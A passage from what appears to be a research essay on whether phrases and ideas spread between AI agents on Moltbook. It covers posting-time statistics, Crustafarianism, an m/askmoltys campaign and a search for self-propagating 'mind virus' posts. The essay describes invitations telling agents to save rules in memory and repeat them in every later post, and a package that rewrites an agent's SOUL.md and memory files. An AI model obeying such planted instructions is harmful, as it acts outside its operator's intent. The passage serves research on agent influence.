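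The researchers also grouped communities that shared many users. On Reddit, average similarity within a group was 0.609, compared with 0.344 when they shuffled the communities between groups. On Moltbook the figures were 0.426 and 0.347. So agents' choice of submolts depended much less on subject than people's choice of communities did, perhaps because every new agent joins the same default submolts. This is evidence against strong homophily by topic between submolts, though agents that comment in the same places may still share an operator or a persona. Commenting was also more one-sided on Moltbook, where many agents commented on others that never replied. That limits mutual influence but doesn't rule out contagion, which only requires one agent to read another.

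The two long studies reach different conclusions about whether submolts are drifting apart. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* found that the average difference between submolts' vocabularies rose by 34% over 18 weeks. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that the meanings of submolts' post titles moved closer together towards the end of July. The studies covered different periods and different sets of submolts, so both may be right. But the measured difference in vocabulary also rises when there are fewer posts to count words in, and the number of posts fell after Moltbook's launch. Comparisons over time should therefore sample the same number of posts from each week.

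### Shuffling the dates of a Moltbook phrase

The shuffle test might do better than these methods. It checks whether linked users start using a phrase closer together in time than they would if their start dates were shuffled. Suppose 12 agents have used the phrase "quiet hours are honest hours". An analyst can't see who read whom, so two agents count as linked if one has commented on the other's posts. The analyst counts how many linked pairs first used the phrase on the same day, then shuffles the dates among the 12 agents and counts again.

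If the phrase is a habit of the model, agents will start using it on unrelated days, the real count will be close to the shuffled ones, and the test will correctly find no sign of influence. But suppose two operators run six agents each, and each operator's agents all comment on one another, which makes 30 linked pairs. One operator gives the phrase to all six agents on 3 February, and the other does so on 10 February. In all 30 linked pairs, both agents start on the same day, while shuffled dates give about 14 such pairs on average. Only two of the 924 ways of dividing the dates among the agents, including the real one, give all 30. The test would report strong evidence of influence, although no agent had learned the phrase from another.

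Any other common cause that reaches linked agents together would bias the test in the same way. A news story may reach m/crypto days before it reaches m/philosophy. Several friends may install the same persona file in the same week and have their agents comment on each other. When a company updates a model, the agents that run on it may all change at once, and the test will count this as influence if those agents are more likely to comment on one another.

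The launch creates a problem that was less severe in the Flickr study. Agents that joined on the same day read the same feed and commented on each other's posts, and none of them could have used the phrase before joining. If the analyst shuffles dates freely, some agents will receive dates from before they joined, which makes the real dates look unusually well ordered. Shuffling only among agents that joined on the same day would fix this, and the archive makes that possible, at least approximately. Shuffling only among agents with the same operator would similarly account for operators, but public profiles seldom show which agents share one.

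## Posting schedules on Moltbook: what timing reveals

Moltbook profiles seldom show what an agent's operator is doing, so Ning Li, a management scholar at Tsinghua University, looked for traces of operators in accounts' posting times. *The Moltbook Illusion* reasons that an agent that wakes on a fixed schedule, called a heartbeat, should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore took even intervals as a sign that an agent was acting on its own, and uneven ones as a sign of human prompting.

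### Scoring an account's regularity

The coefficient of variation measures how uneven the gaps between an account's posts are:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

Two invented accounts each post five times in 16 hours, with a mean gap of 4 hours between posts. The first leaves gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, so its standard deviation is 0.71 hours and its coefficient of variation is 0.18. The second leaves gaps of 0.5, 1, 12 and 2.5 hours, so its standard deviation is 4.68 hours and its coefficient is 1.17. Dividing by the mean makes it possible to compare an account that posts every hour with one that posts every day. An account that posted at completely random moments would have a coefficient of about 1.

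The latest version of the study covers 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts, from Moltbook's launch to 10 February 2026. Ning Li excluded comments, which are often immediate reactions, and gaps of less than a second, which suggest duplicate submissions. Only 9,838 accounts had posted at least five times, the minimum for a score.

| Coefficient of variation | Label | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
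| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1 to 2 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

With the two categories at each end of the scale combined, 15.3% of these accounts were regular and 54.8% irregular. An earlier version, which covered about ten days and required only three posts, had 26.5% regular and 36.8% irregular. The shares changed partly because the same account looks more irregular over a longer record.

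### The outage as a natural experiment

Nobody has a list of which Moltbook posts a person dictated, so Ning Li used a site outage to check the labels. A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January. By the time it returned on 3 February, the site had reset every agent's login credentials, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the return, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall. Ning Li regards this as the strongest validation of the method, because accounts with an attentive person behind them should return first.

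An attentive operator may still leave the writing to the agent. Someone who checks on an agent every day can reconnect it within the hour and then let it follow its schedule.

The outage may also distort the scores. Ning Li gives offline and online times for Moltbook that are 68 hours apart, although the study calls it a 44-hour outage. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the outage and ten times after it, would have 18 gaps of 4 hours and one of 68, which gives a coefficient of variation of 1.94. With a 44-hour outage it would still be 1.46. Ning Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but not removing this one. If it stayed in the calculation, most accounts that posted before the outage and returned promptly would count as irregular. Accounts that joined after the restart, or left before the breach, would have no such gap, so the early returners would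 look unusual even if people had prompted none of them.

The comparison figure is doubtful as well. The 36.9% almost matches the share of irregular accounts in the earlier version, but that share is 54.8% in the latest classification. The labels also depend heavily on the dates covered. When Ning Li applied the method to a moving window, the share of regular accounts ranged from 9.2% in one window before the outage to 47.9% in one after the restart.

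### Four busy accounts and six famous themes

Timing is more convincing as evidence that one person runs several accounts. In the first ten days, four accounts named EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone wrote 131,399 (32.4%) of the 405,707 comments that Ning Li had collected. At least two of them commented on the same post 877 times, with a median gap of 12 seconds between their comments. Of their comments with readable dates, 99.8% came on 5 February. Moltbook shortened its heartbeat that day so that agents checked in eight times as often, but this can't explain why the four accounts went from 35 comments on 3 February to more than 118,000 two days later.

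The best explanation is that one operator ran all four accounts with a script. Several people using the same downloaded script could also produce the 12-second gaps, but they would be unlikely to start and stop together. The 32.4% share is less certain, because it is based on the comments in Ning Li's collection, and Zerhoudi and colleagues counted up to 2.2 million comments on a single day between 4 and 6 February. Anyone counting how many agents have adopted a phrase should treat these four accounts as one.

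The study's best-known result concerns six themes that made Moltbook famous: consciousness, the lobster religion Crustafarianism, hostility to humans, secret languages, cryptocurrency and the phrase "my human". Ning Li searched for the earliest post or comment containing keywords for each theme and looked up the label of the account that wrote it. The first accounts to raise consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency were labelled irregular, and the first to express hostility to humans was labelled mixed. The other two had posted too rarely to classify. None was labelled regular, and Ning Li concluded that people had probably staged most of the spectacle.

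But regular accounts are rare. Four accounts drawn at random from the 9,838 in the table would include no regular account about 51% of the time and at least three irregular ones about 39% of the time, so the result is close to what chance would produce. The keywords are also broad, including "existence" for consciousness and "humans are" for hostility, so the earliest match may not be where a trend began. And even if agents tend to write about consciousness because they share a model, one of them would still be the first to do it.

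Ning Li's other evidence is that most themes became rarer after the outage, as one would expect if people had been promoting them. Posts hostile to humans became about seven times rarer. But the phrase "my human" also became rarer, falling from 17.2% of posts to 7.0%, and Ning Li attributes it to Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. A theme can therefore become rarer after the outage for reasons other than the loss of human promoters.

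The last finding is that human influence fades down a chain of replies. In threads started by irregular accounts, opening posts averaged 119 words, replies to them 65, and replies to those replies 16. Ning Li fitted an exponential curve and reported a half-life of 0.58 replies, against 0.72 in threads started by regular accounts. With a half-life of 0.58, the second drop should be about 30% as large as the first, but the drops are 54 and 49 words. More importantly, length is a poor measure of influence, since a 16-word reply is long enough to repeat a slogan. A motif can also bypass reply chains. In the earlier version, 91% of the material on the six themes was in top-level posts.

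### Irregular machines and regular instructions

If irregular timing reveals human prompting, it should correlate with other signs of prompting. Ning Li used a language model to score posts for promotion, reports of finished tasks and strained talk about being an AI, and checked whether the owners' X accounts had any followers. In the earlier version, irregular accounts scored slightly higher on the content measures and more often had owners without followers. In the latest version, Cramér's V is 0.04 for the association of timing with both content and ownership, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Ning Li interprets this to mean that timing and content capture different kinds of human influence. That is possible, because a script can post advertisements with no person involved. But the outage is then the only real support for the timing method, and that result has the problems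 described above.

An agent's posting can become irregular in many ways without a person directing it. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, points out that an agent may wake because another agent mentioned it, or retry after hitting a limit on requests. Its operator's laptop may shut down, or the operator may run out of paid model use. An agent can also wake on time and decide not to post. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its coefficient over a long record is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its wakings therefore has a coefficient of 0.71 and counts as mixed. It would have to post at more than three quarters of its wakings to count as regular.

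Skipping wakings alone can't raise the expected coefficient of variation above 1, but Moltbook's edits to the heartbeat interval can. An agent that followed its instructions perfectly and posted at every heartbeat, every four hours for the three days before 5 February and every thirty minutes for the three days after, would have a coefficient of 1.24.

Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the irregularity of the 100 most active accounts that were still posting in early March. They included comments, which Ning Li had left out, and called a coefficient of 0.7 or more irregular. Ninety-nine of the 100 accounts were irregular. The busiest had acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person types. These accounts acted in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, which gives a high coefficient without any human prompting.

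One of Ning Li's six themes shows the same problem. The first post on consciousness, from 28 January, discussed error correction in several fields and appears to be by the agent Dominus, whose timing Lewis examined. That night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Software was therefore submitting its text, although the coefficient marks the account as one that a person was prompting. But a person who tells an agent to answer every comment on the page will cause the same burst, so sub-second gaps show that a machine posted the text but not who chose the subject.

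Regular posting doesn't show where the content came from either. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook for a week and scheduled them to wake every 20 minutes. The agents all followed the same seven-step checklist that the researchers had written. An outsider who saw only their timing might call them autonomous. When server problems or request limits interrupted a session, the researchers restarted it by hand, so people also caused irregular timing without adding a new message.

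Ning Li is probably right that people are involved in much of what agents do. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that the OpenClaw agents in its study seldom used their scheduling tools and usually asked for instructions. Most of the actions that looked autonomous involved a person, who might restart a job or trigger a heartbeat by hand. But this kind of involvement is weak evidence that the person supplied a particular phrase.

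#### Operators who never dictate a post

An owner can influence what an agent writes without changing its schedule. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Moltbook posts of 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X, using 43 features that included topics, moral vocabulary, emotion and sentence length. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled other users picked at random. This was also true of agents whose owners had not filled in a public description, and pairs that were alike in one respect tended to be alike in others. Luo and colleagues think the agents pick up their owners' habits in everyday use, from conversations, files and feedback on drafts.

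Some of the resemblance could come from agents influencing their owners. Luo and colleagues collected up to ten of each owner's most recent posts on 7 February, when the agents were already active, and an owner who is excited about Moltbook may start writing about the same topics as their agent. They argue that the owners' posts came before the agents, but they did not restrict the sample to posts written before the agents became active.

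If owners pass on their interests, agents that have never read each other can converge. Suppose two friends read the same newsletter and each discusses it with an agent. Both agents later use a phrase common in the newsletter on Moltbook, each posting on a perfectly regular heartbeat. A timing analysis would label both agents autonomous and might suggest that one had copied the other.

Operators can also carry a motif from one agent to another. For example, a person who sees a Moltbook screenshot on X might tell an agent to join in the joke. The second agent never read the original post, so this is not contagion between agents, although the joke would not have reached the second agent without the first agent's post.

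A few operators may also produce what looks like a site-wide reaction. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) studied how posts about court rulings, security breaches and new AI models turned into claims about AI agents as a group, such as what agents are owed or what threatens them. Over 15 days in April and May, strong claims of this kind appeared in 6.5% of posts about such events and 3.0% of other posts, which suggests that news provokes them. But only 26 of the 227 authors made any, and two authors made 44% of them. A single author made 46% of the claims about legal events. Cha and Kim note that a few accounts whose prompts or training incline them to such language would explain the data equally well. They also could not verify that the accounts were free of human control.

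### Timing the motif instead of the account

A coefficient gives an account one label for its whole history. The heartbeat is more useful for testing whether a particular motif spread, because an agent on a schedule can't respond to a post until it next wakes. The waking-order test is a constructed design that relies on this delay, and the figures in the example are invented.

Suppose a post with an unusual motif appears at 01:00. An agent that wakes at 01:10 can copy it almost at once. An agent that woke at 00:50 on a four-hour schedule can't copy it until 04:50. If the motif spreads through reading, agents should adopt it in the order they wake after 01:00. A news story or a changed instruction file can affect agents whether or not they have read the post.

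The order in which agents take up a motif is not enough by itself to show contagion, because agents also download instructions and look up the news when they wake, as well as reading the feed. If Moltbook changed its instruction file at midnight, the effect would also appear agent by agent in waking order. The test therefore has to compare agents that woke shortly before the post appeared with those that woke shortly after, and check whether use of the motif falls again when the post leaves the feed.

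In a hypothetical population of 1,200 agents, each agent wakes every four hours and writes one post, with 300 agents waking each hour. An agent uses the motif in 2% of its posts by habit, and in 12% if it has just read the post or the new instruction. The post stays high enough in the feed for agents to read it until 03:00. The table shows how many agents in each group are expected to use the motif.

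| Agents that wake between | They copy the post | Instructions changed at 00:00 | Instructions changed at 01:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 and 01:00 | 6 | 36 | 6 |
| 01:00 and 02:00 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 02:00 and 03:00 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 03:00 and 04:00 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

If a change to the instructions at midnight spread the motif, agents would use it more often even before the post appeared, which copying can't explain. A change made at the moment the post appeared would be harder to detect, since only the last hour would differ from what copying predicts. Even that difference could disappear if agents that copied the post wrote popular posts of their own, because agents waking after 03:00 would read those and the motif would stay common. Repeating the test with posts that appear at many different times would solve most of this problem, because Moltbook does not edit its instructions every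 time a new phrase appears. The archived copies of the instruction files are too sparse to check each case. For instance, they show that Moltbook redesigned its checklist in about the first days of March, but not at what hour.

The test assumes that agents woke at different times and that the researcher knows when each one woke, including the times it posted nothing. In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) searched the first week of activity for a four-hour rhythm and found hardly any. Bunching within the four-hour cycle measured 0.03, on a scale from 0 (evenly spread activity) to 1 (all activity at a single moment). Agents may have woken at different times, as the test requires, but the result would look the same if few of them kept to the schedule, and Eziz could not observe individual heartbeats. An outsider could estimate an agent's waking times from a regular series of posts, but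 only about 15% of the accounts that Ning Li classified were regular, and they may not be typical.

The test also requires that agents read the forum only when they wake. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that, on posts that received any comment, the median first comment arrived after 55 seconds, so some accounts evidently watch for new posts all the time. Mentions can also wake an agent early. The test should leave out accounts that watch continuously and treat a use of the motif outside an agent's schedule as a possible sign of a mention or a human prompt. Like the shuffle test, it needs a log of what each agent read each time it woke.

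The assumption most likely to fail is that waking times are unrelated to the agents' traits. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) charts when the 20 most active agents posted and commented. All 20 were more active at some hours than at others, and several did nearly all their posting and commenting within two to six hours of the day. Operators' habits are a likely reason, since an agent on a laptop stops when its owner closes the lid. At 01:00 UTC in winter, it is five in the afternoon in California and two in the morning in Berlin. Agents awake then may have mostly American operators, who follow the same news and may have already given their agents the motif.

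Comparing agents that woke at 00:50 with agents that woke at 01:10 reduces this risk. The hour an agent runs may depend on where its operator lives, but the minute depends largely on when the operator happened to start the program. The researcher can also check how often the same agents used the motif at the same hour on nights without the post. With the current thirty-minute heartbeat, every scheduled agent that is running wakes between 01:00 and 01:30, so the wake times have to be accurate to the minute.

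As with the misspelled Flickr tags, rare motifs work best for the test. Lewis traced "ikhlas", an Arabic word for sincerity, to a comment that an agent called AI-Noon published at 09:32 UTC on 29 January. Another agent, eudaemon_0, joined the site that afternoon and was using the word within hours. But the waking-order test didn't help here, because eudaemon_0 went on to publish a comment every two and a half minutes on average, which meant it was almost always awake and had no delay to measure.

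Researchers who run their own agents can avoid most of these difficulties by assigning each agent a random waking time and logging everything it reads. Some sessions may need to be restarted by hand, as sometimes happened in the study with the 20-minute schedule. Researchers would have to log these restarts and analyze each agent by its assigned time, even if it woke late.

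## Crustafarianism and m/askmoltys: following a motif past its first reader

Waking times can help show that an agent took a motif from a post it read, but showing that the motif then reached agents that never saw that post requires different evidence. The two best-documented cases on Moltbook are Crustafarianism, the lobster religion that helped make the site famous, and a campaign to get agents to post in a submolt called m/askmoltys.

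### Who founded the lobster religion

Crustafarians treat the loss of an agent's context as a kind of death. Their remedy is molting, in which the agent sheds stale information, as a lobster sheds its shell, and keeps the memories that matter. RealClearReligion's *AI Agents Created Their Own Religion, Crustafarianism* (2026), a summary of a Forbes column, dates from 2 February, so the religion appeared within five days of Moltbook's opening.

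Accounts differ on which agent founded Crustafarianism. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a blogger's survey of the site's first weekend, names an agent called Memeothy as the First Prophet and reports that the first 64 agents to join became the 64 Prophets, who may add verses to the scripture. Hyde (2026), in *Prophet bots*, credits an agent called RenBot, the "Shellbreaker", which published five tenets, three rituals and 32 verses. Koetsier's *AI Agents Created Their Own Religion, Crustafarianism, On An Agent-Only Social Network* also names RenBot as the author of *The Book of Molt*. Memeothy may have started the church and RenBot may have written a book for it. It would then matter whether RenBot had read Memeothy's posts, but there is no public record of what either agent read.

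The Forbes list of tenets includes "memory is sacred", "the shell is mutable" and "the congregation is the cache". The church also distributes a package that agents can install, and the package's list has "memory is sacred" and "the soul is mutable" but nothing about a congregation. Two agents might separately call memory sacred, but they are less likely to both go on to call something "mutable", so one list probably derives from the other, or both from an earlier draft. A person could have done the rewriting as easily as an agent.

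According to Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, the founding agent's owner said that the agent started the religion's submolt "while I slept". If that is true, the owner did not dictate the posts that night, but could still have written a persona or had a conversation that led the agent to start the religion. The post gives Crustafarianism's persistence as a reason to suspect human help, because agents on Moltbook founded many things but seldom kept them going. Ning Li's timing analysis also pointed to a human, but it labelled the first account by treating irregular posting as a sign of human prompting, and that link is doubtful.

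### Parts that came with the software

The religion's imagery is older than Moltbook. OpenClaw's *The Lore of CLAWDBOT* (2026) is a page of mock mythology from 4 January, when the software was still called Clawdbot. It already had a space lobster, a "Lobster's Creed", and a list of "Sacred Texts", which were the agent's identity file, memory files and instructions. On 27 January, after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, the developers renamed the software Moltbot and joked that the lobster had molted. Moltbook opened the next day. By 30 January, OpenClaw (2026) had added the molting story to its page.

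Not every agent's prompt included that page. Its header recommends it to anyone writing documentation that mentions the lore. But agents could pick up the theme without it, since the software's names referred to claws and molting and many operators knew the jokes. The table groups the parts of the religion by where an agent could have found them.

| Part of the religion | Source other than another agent's posts |
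|---|---|
| Lobsters, a creed and sacred texts | The software's mock mythology, by 4 January |
| Molting as renewal | The change of name on 27 January |
| Fear of losing one's memory | The default AGENTS.md file, which tells agents that they wake up fresh each session |
| "The heartbeat is prayer", "the soul is mutable" | The default HEARTBEAT.md and SOUL.md files |
| 64 Prophets, Memeothy, the exact verses | The church's website or package, the news, or an operator |

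An agent could therefore have invented a religion of molting lobsters without reading another agent's posts. Suppose one agent in 50 would sooner or later write something religious, and one in five of those would use the lobster theme because it is prominent in the software. Among 50,000 agents, that would produce 200 lobster religions without contagion. Agents also founded many other faiths. Astral Codex Ten describes one called Emergence, whose founder posted hundreds of invitations to join. *Let There Be Claws* found several groups of religious posts within days of the launch and treated them all as Crustafarianism. Their typical words included "eternal prompt", "robotheism" and "covenant", none of which relates to lobsters, so some of these posts may belong to other faiths. The paper does not establish whether prompts or coordination between agents produced them.

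The last row of the table is different because no agent would arrive independently at 64 Prophets led by Memeothy, so an agent that mentions them must have got them from somewhere. The same is probably true of the tenets when an agent quotes several together. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a message to Moltbook from Grok, xAI's chatbot, which cites "memory is sacred" and "context is consciousness" as tenets. Grok was not an OpenClaw agent with those files in its prompt, so it had either read about the religion or received the tenets from the person who asked for the message. A distinctive detail can rule out independent invention, but it doesn't show whether the agent found the detail in a post, on a website or in its operator's instructions.

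*Church of Molt*, a package in the ClawHub registry of add-ons for agents, makes this harder still. According to ClawHub's automated security review, the package's script for joining changes the agent's SOUL.md and a memory file, so later sessions may adopt the church's identity even if the user didn't intend this. An agent that installs the package because of another agent's post has adopted the religion through contagion, but if its owner installs it, the package is a common cause. In both cases, the agent's later religious posts come partly from its own files, so two members can quote the same tenet without having read each other.

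### Searching Moltbook for ideas that ask to be passed on

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for motifs that travelled further than this. They use "mind virus" for an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. They mainly experimented on their own agents, but also searched a public collection of Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026.

They began with about 1.4 million posts and removed those that mentioned a token called mbc-20, which a long spam campaign had promoted, leaving 0.7 million. They filtered these by keywords, such as phrases that ask readers to repost something or change their instructions, which left about 35,000. They then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge whether each post really tried to spread something like a mind virus. About 2,000 posts by only about 400 authors passed, or roughly one in 350 of the posts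 left after the spam removal.

A post that asks to be passed on may not spread. To see whether any had, the researchers searched for related posts by looking for the same links or unusual names, any run of ten identical words, and similar embeddings. All three methods found essentially the same clusters, which at first looked like ideas moving from agent to agent. Closer inspection showed that one agent or a few had written most or all of the posts in each cluster.

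#### The seven accounts behind m/askmoltys

The clearest case was an invitation for readers to describe life with their humans in m/askmoltys, include the invitation in their own future posts, and save these rules in their memory. Papadopoulos and colleagues plotted each account's posts over time and found seven accounts that posted at the same steady rate. One person probably ran all seven. Some other agents that did not post at this rate also followed the invitation's instructions.

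Those agents show that the invitation could make a first hop. A second hop is harder to detect while the seven accounts are still posting, because an agent that repeats the invitation may have read it in one of their posts. Once the seven stop, new agents should keep appearing only if posts by the agents that complied recruit them. But activity in the submolt soon died down, and the other agents' posts disappeared too. Papadopoulos and colleagues concluded that the invitation had travelled one hop at most.

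The invitation had asked the other agents to remember the rule and apply it to every later post. If many had done so, they would have continued after the seven stopped, even without recruiting anyone. They went silent, so it seems that either most of them responded to a post in front of them and then forgot it, or their operators intervened.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a local copy of such a forum, where messages designed to spread likewise seldom got past the first agent. Unrelated posts diluted them, and agents were more suspicious of messages from a social network than of direct messages.

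### The reproduction number

Whether a motif can sustain itself depends on its reproduction number, R, a measure that epidemiologists use for diseases. For a motif, it is the average number of further agents that one carrier causes to take up the motif and pass it on. In a simple case,

R = n × p

where n is the number of agents that read a carrier's posts and don't yet carry the motif, and p is the probability that each of them becomes a carrier. If R is above 1, each generation of carriers is larger than the last. Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same threshold as a number of contacts: a motif tends to spread exponentially if each carrier meets more than 1/p other agents. At a p of 2%, that means more than 50.

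Suppose a few accounts post an invitation, 5,000 agents read it, and 2% of them comply, making 100 carriers. If 20 new agents read each carrier's posts, R is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, and the next generations have about 40, 16, 6, 3 and 1 carriers. About 167 agents comply in total. If 75 new agents read each carrier's posts, R is 1.5 and the next generations grow to 150, 225 and 338, and they keep growing as long as there are enough new readers.

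The two cases differ only in the number of readers, so R depends on the feed as much as on the message. A forum that ranks posts by votes can give one popular carrier thousands of readers and most carriers hardly any. The original accounts can also reach far more agents than their recruits do. In the example, the first posts bring in 100 agents and the next generation only 40. A large first hop is therefore weak evidence about R.

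#### What the sudden silence can show

In the example with an R of 0.4, 67 of the 167 carriers (40%) got the invitation at the second hop or later, yet it would vanish soon after the original accounts stopped. If agents wake every half hour, a generation might take about an hour, because one agent has to read and post before another can read its post. Five generations would pass in an afternoon, so on a chart that covers several weeks, all the posts would seem to end together.

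The end of m/askmoltys is therefore strong evidence that R was below 1, but weaker evidence that there was no second hop. To check for a second hop, a researcher could count the agents that first repeated the invitation after the seven accounts' last posts had left the feed. Agents that joined Moltbook after that date would be the most useful, although they could still find old posts by searching. Counting posts would be misleading because a single agent that saved the rule in its memory could post the invitation for months.

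The seven accounts also didn't stop at random. Their operator may have given up because hardly anyone was responding, in which case interest faded before the accounts went quiet. Activity across Moltbook fell sharply after the launch, and a moderator could have removed the invitation. Checking whether similar submolts declined in the same week would help show whether the fall in overall activity was responsible. But none of these possibilities would make m/askmoltys a successful case of spread.

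### Why Crustafarianism is a partial exception

Most of the other clusters had the same pattern as m/askmoltys. Papadopoulos and colleagues found only one exception, Crustafarianism. One agent wrote most of its posts too, but other agents contributed many more than in the other clusters, and their posts continued for a while after the main poster slowed down, "though not much". A second hop would look like this if R were below 1 but well above zero.

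Human attention could produce the same pattern. Besides the Forbes column of 2 February, Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report on 4 February that mentioned the religion, and Fortune (2026) described its five tenets and *The Book of Molt* on 6 February. Each report could lead operators to send their agents to the church. Those agents would keep arriving after the main poster slowed down, even if no agent had persuaded another.

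Epidemiologists face this problem when travellers bring in a disease from abroad, so they separate imported cases from local ones before estimating R. Suppose 20 agents take up Crustafarianism in one week and another 20 in the next. If the first 20 recruited the second, R is 1 and the religion can just about sustain itself. But if 15 of the second 20 joined because their operators had read the news, the first group recruited only five and R is 0.25, even though the posts would look identical.

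The installation instructions are easier to interpret, because an agent that repeats them is clearly trying to recruit. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents other than the main poster published them in fewer than ten posts. In June, Hyde reported that the church claimed 1,061 adherents on its website. Even if each post came from a different adherent, fewer than one in 100 publicly passed the instructions on. The comparison is rough, since the posts end in March and the website's count may include anyone who ran the script. Still, it suggests that most adherents came through the main poster, the website or their operators. Papadopoulos and colleagues also think the package either was not designed to make agents recruit others or failed to do so.

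So the evidence for a second hop in Crustafarianism is weak. The evidence for the first hop is stronger, because agents repeated details they could not have invented, but some of them may have learned those details from people.

### Spread that the search would miss

Papadopoulos and colleagues describe their Moltbook analysis as rough, and their search was narrow. The keywords removed 95% of the posts left after the spam filter, including any that invited readers in unusual words or in a language the list doesn't cover. If just one in 500 of the roughly 665,000 discarded posts was such an invitation, the search missed about 1,330, compared with the 2,000 it found. Comparing embeddings can recover a paraphrase of a post that the keywords caught, but it can't find an idea if the keywords missed every version of it.

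Removing the mbc-20 posts may also have removed some contagion. These posts were the most repeated material on the site, and although scripts probably wrote most of them, some agents may have copied the format after reading it. Agents can also pass a motif on in comments, which outnumber posts by almost five to one on Moltbook, or on other sites. The church encouraged its followers to take its message to other platforms, where a search of Moltbook would not find it.

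Broader keywords bring in false matches instead. *The Moltbook Illusion* traced Crustafarianism with a list that included "prophet" and "the claw". But "the claw is the law" is a slogan from OpenClaw, and an agent that writes about Islam may mention the Prophet without having heard of Crustafarianism. *Project Sid* (2024), a simulation in which the researchers planted priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, had a similar problem. It counted agents as direct converts if they used the words "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as indirect converts if they said "pasta" or "spaghetti". An agent could therefore count as a convert for mentioning pasta at dinner or for rejecting Pastafarianism by name. Agents could also move up this scale but never down, so the number of converts could not fall even if agents mentioned the religion once and then dropped it.

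The search's most important restriction is that it covered only ideas that include a request to pass them on. Most phrases and jokes that spread among people include no such request. On Moltbook, for example, eudaemon_0 took up the Arabic word "ikhlas" after AI-Noon used it, and AI-Noon did not need to ask anyone to repeat it. Astral Codex Ten noted that eudaemon_0 soon mentioned the word everywhere and described learning more about it in a private conversation with AI-Noon. The blogger suspected that a messaging app had stored AI-Noon's words permanently in eudaemon_0's prompt, and found no other agent that had adopted another's idea in this way.

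If that is right, the word spread very strongly from AI-Noon to its readers, but not visibly from them to others. A search for requests would not have detected either step. To track such a word, a researcher has to choose it before it spreads, know how often agents use it without exposure, and record which agents read it and from whom. The count of carriers should include only agents that read the word in a carrier's post and never in one of AI-Noon's.

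## Talk of resonance and consciousness: comparing models that never met

Talk of consciousness is harder to trace than the word "ikhlas", which hardly any agent would have written without reading it first. Astral Codex Ten found a great deal of such talk on Moltbook in the site's first days, along with reflections on memory and on what carries over from one session to the next. The blogger's own Claude agent wrote comments much like the other agents', but it had read their posts first. Similar talk among models that share no forum helps to show how much of it they would produce without reading each other's posts.

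### Two copies of Claude

In the May 2025 report released with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described conversations between two copies of the model that had been given no task. The copies usually moved from greetings to questions about consciousness, then to gratitude, spiritual poetry, emojis and near silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a process tends to settle into from many starting points. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

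In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. The spiral emoji appeared 15 times on average, but only 16.5% of the conversations had any, and a single conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 spirals.

The two copies share a model and read each other's messages, so both common cause and contagion are at work. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* argues that a bias too slight to notice in one answer can grow very large when a model keeps building on its own output. If each message contained 15% more spiritual language than the one before (an invented figure), a message would contain about 66 times as much after 30 such increases. The length of the conversation seems to matter. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed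 consciousness and thanked each other, but they had typically not reached the poetry or the silence.

This feedback has little chance to build on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) collected 2.2 million comments from the site's first 12 days and found that the vast majority replied directly to a post, not to another comment. An interest in consciousness that appears within a few turns could still be widespread there, but the later stages of the bliss state should be rare.

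It is less clear how much the prompt matters. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish of Anthropic recalls being surprised that generic prompts produced the state, which he had expected to need much more steering. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of the automated tests in which Anthropic gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. But *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) examined two earlier conversations with Claude and stressed how much the interviewer's prompts shaped its religious language. Claude drew that language mostly from established movements, including Buddhism, Hinduism, Gnosticism and the New Age. People wrote about all of these long before chatbots existed, so any model trained on much of the web could have the same vocabulary.

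### Other models talking to themselves

*models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026) ran the same kind of conversation with models from several companies, using five open-ended opening prompts and 30 turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turned to designing frameworks and procedures. When told to talk about climbing, its two copies ended up repeating to each other that climbing grades are local. xAI's Grok drifted into near-nonsense. OLMo, an open model, had no single habit, but the experimenter could test versions from different points in its training. Early in the last stage of training, its conversations covered physics and gene editing. By step 2,300 of that stage, four of five had become short exchanges about stillness and waiting. Five conversations are a very small sample, but they suggest that training can produce this style without any forum.

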